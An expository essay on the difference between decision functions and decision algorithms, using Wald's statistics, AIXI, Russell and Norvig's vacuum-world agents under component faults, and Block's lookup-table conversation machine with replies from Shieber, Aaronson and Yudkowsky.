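# Decision Functions and Decision Algorithms: What an Agent Does and How It Computes What to Do

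## Functions, algorithms and the agents that run them

A decision function maps what an agent observes to what it does. A decision algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that takes the observations as input and produces the action. The word "agent" has a broad meaning in this field. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig apply it to anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, including a person, a robot, and a program that reads keystrokes and writes files.

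Two agents can share a decision function but have different decision algorithms. For example, a chess player who has memorised an opening may give the same replies to an opponent's moves as a player who works out each reply. If outcomes depend only on what an agent does, a theory of good decisions needs only the decision function, which maps observations to actions. The theory also needs information about the algorithm if outcomes depend on how the agent arrives at its action, perhaps because thinking takes time or because somebody else can inspect the procedure.

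### Functions and algorithms

In mathematics, a function is a set of pairs. Each pair consists of an input and an output, and no input is paired with two different outputs. For example, the function "double" on the whole numbers is the set {(0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6), …}. A function has no steps, duration or location, so it makes no sense to ask how fast it is. Two functions that contain the same pairs are the same function.

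Mathematicians have also used "function" to mean a rule. Alonzo Church, the logician who devised the lambda calculus (a notation for defining functions and applying them), called a function "a rule of correspondence", in a passage that Paulson quotes in *Introduction to the λ-calculus* (2024). A rule is more than a set of pairs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012), "add one" and "add two, then subtract one" are different rules that give the same value for every number. They are one function if functions are sets of pairs, but may well count as two if functions are rules. The simplest way to avoid the ambiguity is to keep "function" for the set of pairs and use "algorithm" for the rule.

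Computer scientists have found "algorithm" hard to define. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, starts from a standard textbook's definition of an algorithm as any "well-defined computational procedure" that takes values as input and produces values as output. He complains that "procedure" is as vague as "algorithm", and that a 1,180-page technical book offers this definition only "informally". For most purposes, an algorithm can be roughly defined as a finite list of instructions that a person or a machine can carry out one at a time, with no further judgment about what the instructions mean.

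Doubling a number shows the difference between a function and an algorithm. The number six is 110 in binary notation (one four, one two, no units). One way to double it is to add it to itself column by column from the right, carrying a 1 whenever a column adds up to two or more. The result is 1100, which is twelve. Another way is to shift every digit one place to the left and put a 0 in the gap, which also gives 1100 but requires no addition. Both algorithms correctly double every whole number, so they compute the same function. Computer scientists call algorithms that give the same output for every input extensionally equivalent.

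Adding a binary number to itself and shifting its digits one place to the left both double it, but the two procedures differ in almost every other respect. Only adding requires carrying. If the carrying fails, adding returns 0 for every number, because each column is either 0 + 0 or 1 + 1 and both leave a 0, while shifting still doubles correctly. Adding a number to itself doubles it in any notation, whereas shifting by one place in decimal multiplies it by ten. The function "double" involves no carrying and is not tied to any notation. Only a run of one of the procedures, on a particular machine or sheet of paper, has a start and an end time.

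### How many programs a function has

A program is an algorithm written out in a particular language. Yanofsky arranges programs, algorithms and functions on three levels, with many items on each level corresponding to a single item on the level below. If a professor explains a sorting method and sends the class home to code it, the students come back with many programs for one algorithm. There are also many algorithms for one function. Mergesort splits a list in two, sorts the halves and merges them; quicksort picks an item, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and repeats this on each part. Both compute the function that pairs every list with its sorted version. (Where one algorithm stops and another begins is a matter on which people can reasonably disagree, as Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008).)

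A deterministic program that always halts computes exactly one function. Because it halts, it produces an output for every input, and because it is deterministic, it produces the same output each time it runs on the same input. The function is the set of these input-output pairs. A program that runs forever on some inputs computes only a partial function, which is undefined on those inputs. A program that makes random choices may do different things on the same input. A function can still describe it, but that function's outputs are probabilities of actions instead of actions.

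Every computable function, by contrast, has infinitely many programs. ProofWiki's *Infinitely Many Programs for URM Computable Function* gives a simple proof for an idealised computer with numbered storage registers. The proof starts with any program for the function and adds some number of idle instructions at the front, each of which copies a register onto itself. It then corrects the line numbers in the program's jump instructions so that every jump lands on the same instruction as before. The longer program has the same outputs as the original, and any number of idle instructions can be added, so there are infinitely many such programs. Padding makes only a trivial difference between programs, but the two ways of doubling are evidence that programs for one function can also differ in substance.

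It can also be hard to tell whether two programs compute the same function. Yanofsky points out that this question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every pair of programs. Some pairs, such as "add" and "shift", are easy.

Finally, some functions have no program that computes them. Programs are finite texts, so we can list them all as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Define a function d by letting d(n) be one more than the output of Pₙ on input n if Pₙ halts on that input and outputs a number, and 0 otherwise. This defines a function because each n has exactly one output. But no program computes d, because any program that always halts with a number is some Pₙ in the list, and its output on input n is one less than d(n).

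A decision theorist can therefore specify an ideal agent's mapping that no machine can compute. Hutter (2003) gives an example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. His ideal agent, AIXI, always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. The expectation covers every computable environment that the agent might be in and gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he concedes that it is uncomputable, so it has a decision function and no decision algorithm. As a substitute he constructs AIXItl, which competes only with agents whose programs stay within a length l and a computing time t. AIXItl is computable, but its computing time is of the order of t × 2ˡ, so each additional bit of permitted program length doubles the computing time.

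### How theories describe a decision-maker

The term "decision function" is best known from statistics. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, built a general theory of decision functions for people who must act on incomplete data. One example in his *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) is the inspection of a factory lot. An unknown proportion of the units is defective, testing every unit would cost too much, and the inspector must accept or reject the whole lot based on a sample. Wald's decision function assigns one value to each set of observations the inspector might have made so far. The value is either a final decision to accept or reject the lot or an instruction about which units to test next. Wald also allows randomised decision functions, whose values are probabilities over those options.

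Wald judges a decision function entirely by its risk, which is the expected loss from wrong final decisions plus the expected cost of making the observations. In a worked example, he compares two rules for deciding whether an unknown mean lies below zero. Both use nine observations, each at a cost of c, but one rule is based on their average and the other on their median. Wherever an error does any harm, the risk of either rule is 9c plus the probability of that error. The risk therefore includes the cost of observation but leaves out the cost of calculation. Two clerks could apply the rule based on the average in different ways. One adds up the nine numbers and divides by nine, while the other adds them up and only checks whether the total is above zero, which always leads to the same decision. In Wald's theory, both clerks have the same decision function and the same risk, even though only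 one of them does the division.

The concept is still used in this very broad form. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) restates it as covering every mapping from data to action. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that a statistical decision function need not involve any inference about the true state of the world, although some go from data to inference to action. Strictly speaking, the inference belongs to an algorithm, since the function pairs the same data with the same actions whether or not anyone draws an inference in between.

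Researchers on planning, who study how to choose actions over many steps under uncertainty, call a similar object a policy. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) define a policy as a mapping from observable histories, which record everything the agent has observed and done so far, to actions. Their running example is an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. One of its policies is to move clockwise from the mailroom and the coffee room and counterclockwise from the other three locations. When the robot can observe the full state of its world and its rewards add up over time, the best policy can depend only on the current state and the time. If the robot can observe nothing, a policy is a fixed list of actions.

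Boutilier and colleagues remark that their framework fits two views of an agent equally well. In one, the agent is an autonomous decision-maker. In the other, an engineer works out the policy in advance and programs it into a device, which executes it without further deliberation. One framework can serve for both because the mapping can be identical.

Hutter uses the word "policy" differently. In each cycle of interaction, his agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept and a reward. He models a deterministic agent as a Turing machine, p, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, and he calls this machine the agent's policy. A few paragraphs later he also gives the name p to the function that the machine computes. A policy in the sense of Boutilier and colleagues has no internal workings, whereas Hutter's machine has its own work tape, which the environment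 cannot read and on which the machine may do a lot of computation or very little before it writes its action.

The double use of the letter is harmless within Hutter's model because the environment receives only the agent's output. If one machine replaces another that computes the same function, nothing changes that the environment could respond to. Hutter therefore searches the set of behaviours for the best agent, and treats that search as finite even though there are infinitely many machines. For example, with two possible actions, two possible percepts and a lifetime of three cycles, the agent has to act on seven percept histories (one before any percept, two after the first and four after the second), so there are 2⁷ = 128 mappings from histories to actions. Replacing one machine with another that computes the same function could matter if another party could read the work tape or the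 program itself.

Russell and Norvig avoid the ambiguity by using two terms. The "agent function" is the abstract mapping from percept histories to actions, and the "agent program" is a concrete implementation that runs within some physical system. The first corresponds to the decision function, and the second to the decision algorithm in its written form.

### Expected utility and the Prisoner's Dilemma

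To say that one policy is better than another, a theory needs a measure of value. The usual one is expected utility. Let U(h) be the utility of a complete history h, that is, a number for how good it is that events unfold in that way. The expected utility of a policy π is then

EU(π) = Σₕ Pr(h | π) × U(h)

where the sum runs over all possible histories and Pr(h | π) is the probability of the history h if the agent follows π. Suppose that the office robot's attempts to move succeed nine times in ten, that a delivered coffee is worth 10, and that a second attempt costs 1. The policy "try once, then give up" has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The policy "try, and after a failure try once more" has three possible histories, and its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.09 × 9 + 0.01 × (−1) = 9.8. The second attempt is worth making.

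The formula doesn't include the robot's program. The policy determines the probabilities and the history determines the utility, so any two programs that compute the same policy get the same score. This is convenient, but it assumes that a program affects the world only through the policy it computes. That assumption could fail, since a history might go differently for a slow program than for a fast one.

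The Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard problem for testing theories of choice. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The exact payoffs can vary as long as their order stays the same. In the table below, Player 1's payoff is listed first and Player 2's second.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
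| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So Player 1 gets more by defecting in either case, and by symmetry the same holds for Player 2. But if both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, whereas they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Expected utility also seems to favor defection. Let q be the probability that Player 2 cooperates. Player 1's expected utility is then 3q for cooperating and 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, for defecting, which is greater by 1 + q for any q. This comparison assumes that q is the same in both expressions. If Player 2 were certain to make the same choice as Player 1, for example because both run the same deterministic program on the same input, q would be 1 in the expression for cooperation and 0 in the expression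 for defection. Cooperating would then have an expected utility of 3, and defecting 1.

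## A two-room vacuum cleaner: why a simple reflex agent is an algorithm

In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig use a toy problem called the vacuum world to distinguish what an agent does from the program that makes it do so. A robot vacuum cleaner occupies one of two squares, A on the left and B on the right, either of which may be dirty. Its sensors detect which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so it has four possible percepts, or sensor readings at one moment. The cleaner has three actions. Suck cleans the square it is on, Left moves it to A, and Right moves it to B. Left has no effect on A, and Right has no effect on B. Clean squares stay clean. The cleaner runs for 1,000 steps and earns one point per step for each clean square.

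One simple policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. It produces this mapping:

| Percept | Action |
|---|---|
| A, Clean | Right |
| A, Dirty | Suck |
| B, Clean | Left |
| B, Dirty | Suck |

The agent function covers whole percept histories, so a full table for only ten steps would have 1,398,100 rows. Four rows are enough here because the policy ignores everything except the latest percept. Russell and Norvig call an agent of this type a simple reflex agent. It applies condition-action rules ("if this condition holds, take that action") to the current percept alone. Their program for it has three lines, which amount to the following:

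```
if the square is dirty, return Suck
otherwise, if the cleaner is on A, return Right
otherwise, if it is on B, return Left
```

The program's only input is the current percept, because the environment supplies nothing else at that moment. A program whose actions depended on earlier percepts would have to store them. The terms were not yet settled in the 1995 edition of *Intelligent Agents*, which uses the word "mapping" and defines the agent program as "a function" that implements this mapping.

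### One run of the program

Suppose that the cleaner starts on A and both squares are dirty. The sensors deliver the percept [A, Dirty]. The program first tests whether the square is dirty. It is, so the program returns Suck without checking the location, and the suction motor starts. At the second step the percept is [A, Clean]. The first test fails, the second succeeds, and the program returns Right. At the third step the percept is [B, Dirty] and the program returns Suck again, after which both squares are clean. At the fourth step the percept is [B, Clean], so the first two tests fail, the third succeeds, and the program returns Left. The cleaner then moves back and forth until its time runs out.

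If we count the points after each action, the cleaner gets 1 point at each of the first two steps and 2 points at each of the remaining 998, or 1,998 in total. No agent can do better from this start, because cleaning both squares takes two Suck actions with a move between them.

The mapping leaves out most of what happened in this run. Its row for [B, Clean] contains the percept and the action from the fourth step, but not the three tests between them. We can't tell from the mapping that the program checks for dirt before location, or how long it takes to choose an action. If each test takes a millisecond, the program needs one millisecond on a dirty square, two on a clean A and three on a clean B. The mapping also has no working parts, so it doesn't show that a fault could occur in any of the three tests.

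### Three programs and one broken part

We can call the program above "dirt-first". A "location-first" program produces the same mapping by a different route:

```
if the cleaner is on A:
    if the square is dirty, return Suck; otherwise, return Right
otherwise, if it is on B:
    if the square is dirty, return Suck; otherwise, return Left
```

A "look-ahead" program can produce the mapping without any condition-action rules. It takes the actions in the order Left, Right, Suck and predicts two things about each: where the cleaner will be afterwards, and whether the square it is on now will be clean. An action scores 2 points if that square will be clean, and 1 point if the cleaner will be on a different square, since the other square may need cleaning. The program returns the action with the highest score, or the earliest of them in the list if there is a tie. (This makes it a small could/would/should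 algorithm, one that lists alternatives, estimates the payoff of each and takes the best.) Its scores are as follows:

| Percept | Left | Right | Suck | Action returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Clean | 2 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| A, Dirty | 0 | 1 | 2 | Suck |
| B, Clean | 3 | 2 | 2 | Left |
| B, Dirty | 1 | 0 | 2 | Suck |

The three programs are extensionally equivalent, since they return the same action for each of the four percepts. They also share a component that compares two locations and outputs "same" or "different". Dirt-first and location-first use it to check the current location against A and B. Look-ahead uses it to check the predicted location against the current one. Now suppose this component breaks and always outputs "different". The sensors still work, so the percepts are the same four as before.

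| Percept | Dirt-first, faulty | Location-first, faulty | Look-ahead, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Clean | no action | no action | Left |
| A, Dirty | Suck | no action | Suck |
| B, Clean | no action | no action | Left |
| B, Dirty | Suck | no action | Suck |

Dirt-first still sucks up dirt, because it checks for dirt before it uses the location, but it can't move. Location-first can't enter either of its branches, so it does nothing. In look-ahead, every action now gets the extra point for ending on a different square. On a dirty square, Suck still scores highest, with 3 points against 1 for each of the other actions. On a clean square, all three actions score 3, and the program returns Left because Left comes first in the list.

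If both squares are dirty and the cleaner starts on B, the location-first cleaner scores 0 over 1,000 steps. The dirt-first cleaner cleans B, stops there and scores 1,000. The look-ahead cleaner cleans B, moves left, cleans A and then pushes against the left-hand edge for the rest of the run. It scores 1,998, as much as an intact cleaner. If it starts on A instead, it never reaches B and scores 1,000. The order of the action list made no difference while the component worked, because the highest score was never tied. With the component broken, that order determines which starting square gives the higher score.

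Published versions of the reflex program differ in a similar way. *The Vacuum World*, a notebook of Python code that accompanies the textbook, returns Left for any clean square whose location is not A, without testing for B. The textbook's program does test for B, and returns nothing if that test also fails. With the broken component, the notebook's cleaner would go left from every clean square, while the textbook's would stand still.

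Some faults leave equivalent programs behaving identically. If the location sensor sticks at A, each of the three programs receives either [A, Clean] or [A, Dirty], which are both in the original mapping. All three suck on dirty squares and go right from clean ones, wherever they are. The same holds for any fault that only replaces one of the four percepts with another. The programs can behave differently only if the fault lies inside a program or produces an input outside those four.

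### Why a mapping cannot act

Even in a simple reflex agent, the percept and the action are separate events. Light reaches a sensor, and then a motor starts. If the cleaner sucks on dirty squares and not on clean ones, the two readings must leave something inside it in different states, and that difference must determine whether the motor starts. A set of percept-action pairs can't do this, because it contains ([A, Dirty], Suck) whether or not anyone has built a vacuum cleaner. *Behavior versus structure*, an undated page on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), makes the same point about AI systems in general, that a physical mechanism produces the behaviour of any real system.

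So anything that acts on its percepts must carry out some procedure, however short. The cleaner's procedure is an algorithm in the ordinary sense because a machine can follow its three lines without further judgment, and it always finishes within three tests.

The gap between a mapping and a procedure is easier to see where the right output is less obvious. The 1995 edition of *Intelligent Agents* treats the square-root key on a calculator as an agent. The ideal mapping pairs each positive number x with the positive number whose square is x, to about 15 decimal places. This specifies what the display should show, but not how to compute it. Newton's method computes it by starting with the guess z = 1 and repeatedly replacing z with z − (z² − x)/(2z) until z² is close enough to x. For x = 1.4, the guesses begin 1, 1.2, 1.1833, and the correct answer is about 1.1832.

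A vacuum cleaner need not contain a computer that works through lines of code. Russell and Norvig remark that a reflex agent may be just a collection of logic gates. Suppose that one wire carries a 1 when the square is dirty and another carries a 1 when the cleaner is on B. The dirt wire can drive the suction motor directly. A NOT gate reverses the dirt signal, and an AND gate combines the result with the location signal to drive the cleaner left. To drive it right, a second NOT gate reverses the location signal, and a second AND gate combines that with the reversed dirt signal. This circuit is another procedure for the same four-row mapping. It doesn't test one condition after another, but it still has steps, because an AND gate's output is unreliable until the NOT gate that feeds it has settled.

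A program printed on paper can't act either, which is why Russell and Norvig define an agent as an architecture (the physical device, with its sensors and actuators) plus a program. But once we know which machine runs a program, the program determines what the machine does at each stage, whereas the mapping doesn't, since dirt-first, location-first, look-ahead and the circuit all fit it. The argument therefore shows that every agent that acts has some algorithm, but it doesn't show which one the agent has.

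This conclusion doesn't imply that the cleaner deliberates or is intelligent. Look-ahead and dirt-first are both algorithms, although only look-ahead compares alternatives. Nor does the conclusion imply that describing a device as an agent is always useful. Russell and Norvig point out that we could call a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone types "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help us understand it.

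### Is the difference only verbal?

A sceptic could accept this argument and still think that the difference between function and algorithm is only verbal for an agent this small. The program has three lines, and anyone can read the mapping's four rows off them. *Agent functions and programs*, a university lecture slide, describes an agent as "completely specified" by its agent function. Russell and Norvig are slightly more cautious and say that once we have specified an agent's action for every percept sequence, we have said "more or less everything there is to say about the agent".

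The sceptic is right about predicting what an intact cleaner will do. Anyone who knows the four rows and the state of the two squares can work out every action in the run without knowing which program the cleaner uses. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, makes a similar point about adaptive systems in general. Economists can often predict how a profit-maximising firm will change its prices after a new sales tax without knowing how the firm makes decisions. Similarly, a clock can tell the time whether it is driven by weights or a battery.

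The mapping is also enough to explain some failures. Suppose that every move costs a point and that the cleaner can also do nothing. In the run above it makes 998 moves, so its score falls from 1,998 to 1,000, while an agent that stopped once both squares were clean would score 1,997. Rewriting the program won't solve the problem if the mapping stays the same, and neither will changing the mapping if the action still depends only on the current percept. A cleaner that does nothing when it is on a clean B will leave a dirty A untouched if it starts on a clean B, and the same is true with the squares reversed. A cleaner that leaves every clean square never stops moving. The cleaner needs to remember whether it has already visited the other square.

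But prediction is easy here because nothing pushes the cleaner to its limits. Simon compares this to a bridge in normal use, which is just a level surface for vehicles. We learn about its materials only when it is overloaded.

The score of 1,998 assumes that the cleaner chooses and completes an action within each step. If its machine can make only four comparisons per step, dirt-first and location-first still have enough time, since they never need more than three. Look-ahead needs eight (two for each of the three actions and two more to find the highest score), so it takes two steps per action and scores 1,994. *Intelligent Agents* includes an exercise on whether a machine that is twice as fast changes the agent function. Here, doubling the speed would leave the function's four rows unchanged but raise look-ahead's score to 1,998.

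The program also matters to anyone who wants to modify the agent. If the owner replaces the suction motor with a mop, the correct response to dirt becomes Mop. The owner has to replace "Suck" once in dirt-first but twice in location-first, and an owner who misses the second instance will have a cleaner that mops A but still tries to suck up the dirt in B. The difference is small here but grows with the complexity of the task. In Russell and Norvig's example, an automated taxi has to adjust its driving when it starts to rain. A taxi that chooses actions by predicting their results can update its estimate of how well the brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour changes accordingly. If the taxi runs on condition-action rules instead, somebody has to rewrite many of them.

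A better reply for the sceptic is that a cleaner with a broken component is a different agent with a different mapping, and that each column of the table of faults describes one such agent completely. This is true, but nobody could have worked out those columns from the original four rows, which are the same for all three programs. The sceptic might then add the component's condition as another input, so that a larger mapping covers both working and broken cleaners. That mapping would predict the faulty behaviour correctly, but to write it down we would first have to know that the cleaner contains a part that compares locations, and what the program does with that part's output.

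## A conversation machine with stored replies: why a lookup table is an algorithm

A mapping cannot act, but a lookup table seems to come close. It is a mapping that somebody has written out row by row and put inside a machine. Russell and Norvig call an agent that works this way a table-driven agent. Its program in *Intelligent Agents* keeps two things in memory and carries out three instructions at every step:

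```
in memory: percepts, a list that starts empty
in memory: table, with an action for every possible percept history

add the new percept to the end of percepts
find the row of table that matches percepts
return the action in that row
```

In lecture notes on the program, Pollett (2022) compares the list of percepts to a variable that keeps its value between calls, and the table to a constant.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner runs this program and starts on A with both squares dirty. The first percept is [A, Dirty], and the row for that one-percept history returns Suck. The second percept is [A, Clean], so the program looks for the history "[A, Dirty], [A, Clean]" and finds Right. The third is [B, Dirty], and the row for all three percepts returns Suck. The three-line reflex program takes the same actions, but this program chooses them only by matching the history so far against the histories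 in the table, with no test for dirt.

### The rows and the procedure that reads them

The rows are data, so they can't start a motor by themselves. To use them, a machine has to turn its sensor readings into a key, find the row with that key, and read off the action.

The machine can also find the row by calculating its position in the table. Suppose we number the percepts from 1 to 4 in the order [A, Clean], [A, Dirty], [B, Clean], [B, Dirty], and sort the rows by length of history and then by these numbers. The machine starts from 0, and at each step it multiplies its current number by 4 and adds the number of the new percept. In the run above, this gives 2, then 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, then 4 × 9 + 4 = 40. Row 40 contains Suck.

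A second machine could compare its history with row 1, row 2 and so on until it finds a match. A third could start in the middle of the table, discard the half that can't contain its history, and repeat this on the remaining half. If the table covers ten steps, the third machine needs at most 21 comparisons. The second needs at least 349,525 at the tenth step, because all the shorter histories come first, and it can need as many as 1,398,100. At a millisecond per comparison, a cleaner using the second method would take about 6 to 23 minutes to choose that one action.

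All three algorithms work on the same table, and its rows don't determine which one a machine uses. A lookup table with any of them built in is an algorithm in the same sense as the reflex program.

The ten-step lookup table differs from most other algorithms in how corrections and misprints affect it. Changing Suck to Mop takes one correction in dirt-first but 699,050 in the table, because half of all histories end on a dirty square. A misprint in one table entry affects only the history that leads to it, while a misprint in dirt-first's first line affects what the agent does on every dirty square.

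### How the table grows

An agent with |P| possible percepts that acts T times needs a table of |P| + |P|² + … + |P|ᵀ rows, one for each percept history it could have at each step. With four percepts and ten steps, the table has 4 + 16 + 64 + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100 rows, while the reflex agent needs only four.

Each additional step makes the table about four times as large. For the 1,000 steps in the textbook's version of the problem, the table would have about 10⁶⁰² rows, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. A complete table is therefore too large to build even for a vacuum cleaner that cleans two rooms. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for chess would have at least 10¹⁵⁰ rows. For a taxi that drives for an hour with a single camera, the number of rows would have about 250 billion digits.

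They give four reasons why this approach to building agents fails. No physical agent could store such a table, no designer would have time to write it, and no agent could learn all the entries from experience. Even when a table is small enough to build, the designer has no guidance about what to put in it. But they add that the table-driven agent does what we want, since it implements the desired agent function. Their objections are about the difficulty of storing, writing and learning the table, which a description of the mapping alone leaves out.

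### Block's conversation machine

Philosophers have also used this design in arguments about what intelligence is. In the Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Some people have defined intelligence as the ability to pass this test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) makes the definition harder to refute by restating it as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli. (The word "capacity" means that people who are paralysed or choose to act stupid can still count as intelligent.) He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, no thought or reason.

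Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every such string that reads as a conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is over.

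In another version, the programmers write one reply to each remark the judge might make at each point, and the conversation follows one branch of a tree. The machine is a table-driven agent whose percepts are the judge's remarks. It can appear to remember things because each row of its table corresponds to the whole conversation so far. If the judge mentions a sister called Ann early on, the machine can ask about Ann half an hour later, because the programmers have written a separate continuation for every name the judge might have used.

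Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. But the machine can respond sensibly to anything, so this capacity is not enough for intelligence. An intelligent being could have the same capacity, so the difference between them must be in how they produce their responses. Block calls this view psychologism. It implies that two agents could have the same decision function, but only one of them might be intelligent because their decision algorithms differ.

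The argument depends on the premise that the machine isn't intelligent. Block supports this premise with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and so on. His brilliant play is no evidence that he is intelligent, because he only copies moves that the grandmasters chose.

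The story explains how good performance can mislead us, but the premise rests on the machine's processing, which Block describes as "of the most elementary sort". In a footnote, he says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, in which case there would be nobody for it to echo. He doesn't say exactly what richer processing would be, but he suggests that it may involve general principles of learning and problem-solving. He argues that he doesn't need to say more, because a clear counterexample is enough to refute a definition. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. This is a fair reply to anyone who already agrees that looking up sentences is too simple to count as thinking, but it gives others little reason to change their minds.

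Block also allows that intelligent beings can think in different ways. He imagines Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument rules out only one type of processing.

### Whether the machine could exist

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The tree is smaller because it branches only at the judge's 50 remarks, but on the same assumptions it still has 10⁷⁵⁰ complete branches. A smaller vocabulary doesn't help enough. In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, calculates that a table of all conversations with twenty remarks of ten words each would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries even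 in Basic English, a simplified version of the language with 850 words.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, asks how long a test such a machine could pass under the laws of physics. His earlier estimate was based on the age of the universe, and he now shortens it by accounting for communication time. A larger store takes up more space, and a reply from its far edge can't travel faster than light. In a blog post about the paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he puts the limit at "no more than a few seconds", which he considers too short to count as a Turing Test.

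Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. A single conceivable counterexample refutes the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly, even if the machine would be too large to fit in the universe. He also speculates that matter may be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes might fit inside a human head. Because people get bored and misread sentences, he thinks a machine with fewer stored conversations and some conversational tricks might do as well as most people. But he concedes that such tricks only postpone the point at which the table becomes too large.

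Shieber and Block can both be right, because Block argues against a definition of intelligence and Shieber defends a test. Shieber's defense is that if no memorizing machine can keep up a conversation for more than a few seconds, then a machine that converses well for an hour must be doing something other than memorizing. This leaves open what else we could infer about the machine.

A related objection is that the machine works only for conversations up to a fixed length. The ten-step table for the vacuum cleaner has no row for an eleventh percept, whereas dirt-first carries on, so the two programs are extensionally equivalent only over the first ten steps. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing Test that lasted 500 years. To say that a person would go on indefinitely if we set aside death, boredom and limited memory, we have to distinguish the person's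 language ability from memory and motivation, and a theory that defines intelligence purely by behaviour can't use those distinctions.

### Tables and computational complexity

The table also challenges the claim that no computer could converse like a human. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, assumes that two people never need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table listing one person's next action after every possible exchange up to that length would be far too large for the observable universe, but it would be finite, so the function from exchanges to actions is computable. Aaronson directs this argument at Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who holds that human mathematicians can do things that no computer can. Penrose responded that a computer might produce the right output by chance,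 without any understanding. Aaronson considers this a retreat, because it judges computers by what goes on inside them instead of by what they can do.

In Aaronson's view, a sceptic would have to claim that every program that passes the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that a lookup table is essentially the best we can do. A table grows exponentially because there are 2ⁿ possible inputs if the judge's remarks add up to n bits. Going from 10 bits to 20 raises the number of inputs from 1,024 to 1,048,576, whereas a program whose size grew in proportion to n² would become only four times as large. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for the sceptic's claim and little hope of proving it soon. Mathematicians can't yet prove even the much better-defined conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check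 but hard to find.

Others have used the same difference in size to argue about minds. The philosopher John Searle designed his Chinese Room thought experiment to show that a program could pass the Turing Test without understanding anything. Some critics reply that it leads us to imagine something as crude as a giant table. They say a compact program that passed would have to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason. On this view, a table and a compact program could give identical answers, but only the compact program would have a mind. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position.

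Block considers a similar proposal, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. He replies that anyone who accepts this has already accepted psychologism, because it sets a condition on internal processing. The proposal also faces a dilemma. If an intelligent system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of the conversation machine might qualify. But if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might not qualify, since our methods may work only because the problems we face are small.

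Block adds an example that involves no combinatorial explosion. A computer works out your responses by repeatedly solving the same equations to calculate the path of every particle in your body. He believes that this computer isn't thinking either, though he admits that his argument is incomplete. The example is less convincing than the table because a simulation of every particle in a brain includes a counterpart to each stage by which the brain reaches its answer, while the table contains only the answers.

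### Where the entries came from

A table with the right replies is very unlikely to arise by chance. Even the ten-step table for the vacuum cleaner has 1,398,100 entries, each with three possible actions. If we filled it in at random, the probability of reproducing the reflex agent's mapping would be about 1 in 10⁶⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰. Yudkowsky therefore asks where the table came from, a question that philosophers usually skip in thought experiments.

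Yudkowsky discusses consciousness using the example of a table that lists what a particular human brain would do in response to every possible input. The obvious way to make one is to take a full specification of the brain and compute its response to each input in advance. The table's replies would then include remarks about consciousness because a conscious algorithm had produced them. He compares the table to a cellphone, which can produce philosophical remarks because a philosopher is at the other end of the line.

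Suppose instead that somebody generates an enormous number of random tables and picks out one that behaves like a human. Yudkowsky argues that whatever did the picking was probably conscious, and that the table is still like a cellphone, only one step further removed. He thinks a table drawn by pure chance wouldn't be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. This is close to Block's view that a conversation machine made by accident would be just as unintelligent as one made by programmers. Block bases his judgment on the process that reads the table's entries, while Yudkowsky looks mainly at the process that selected them.

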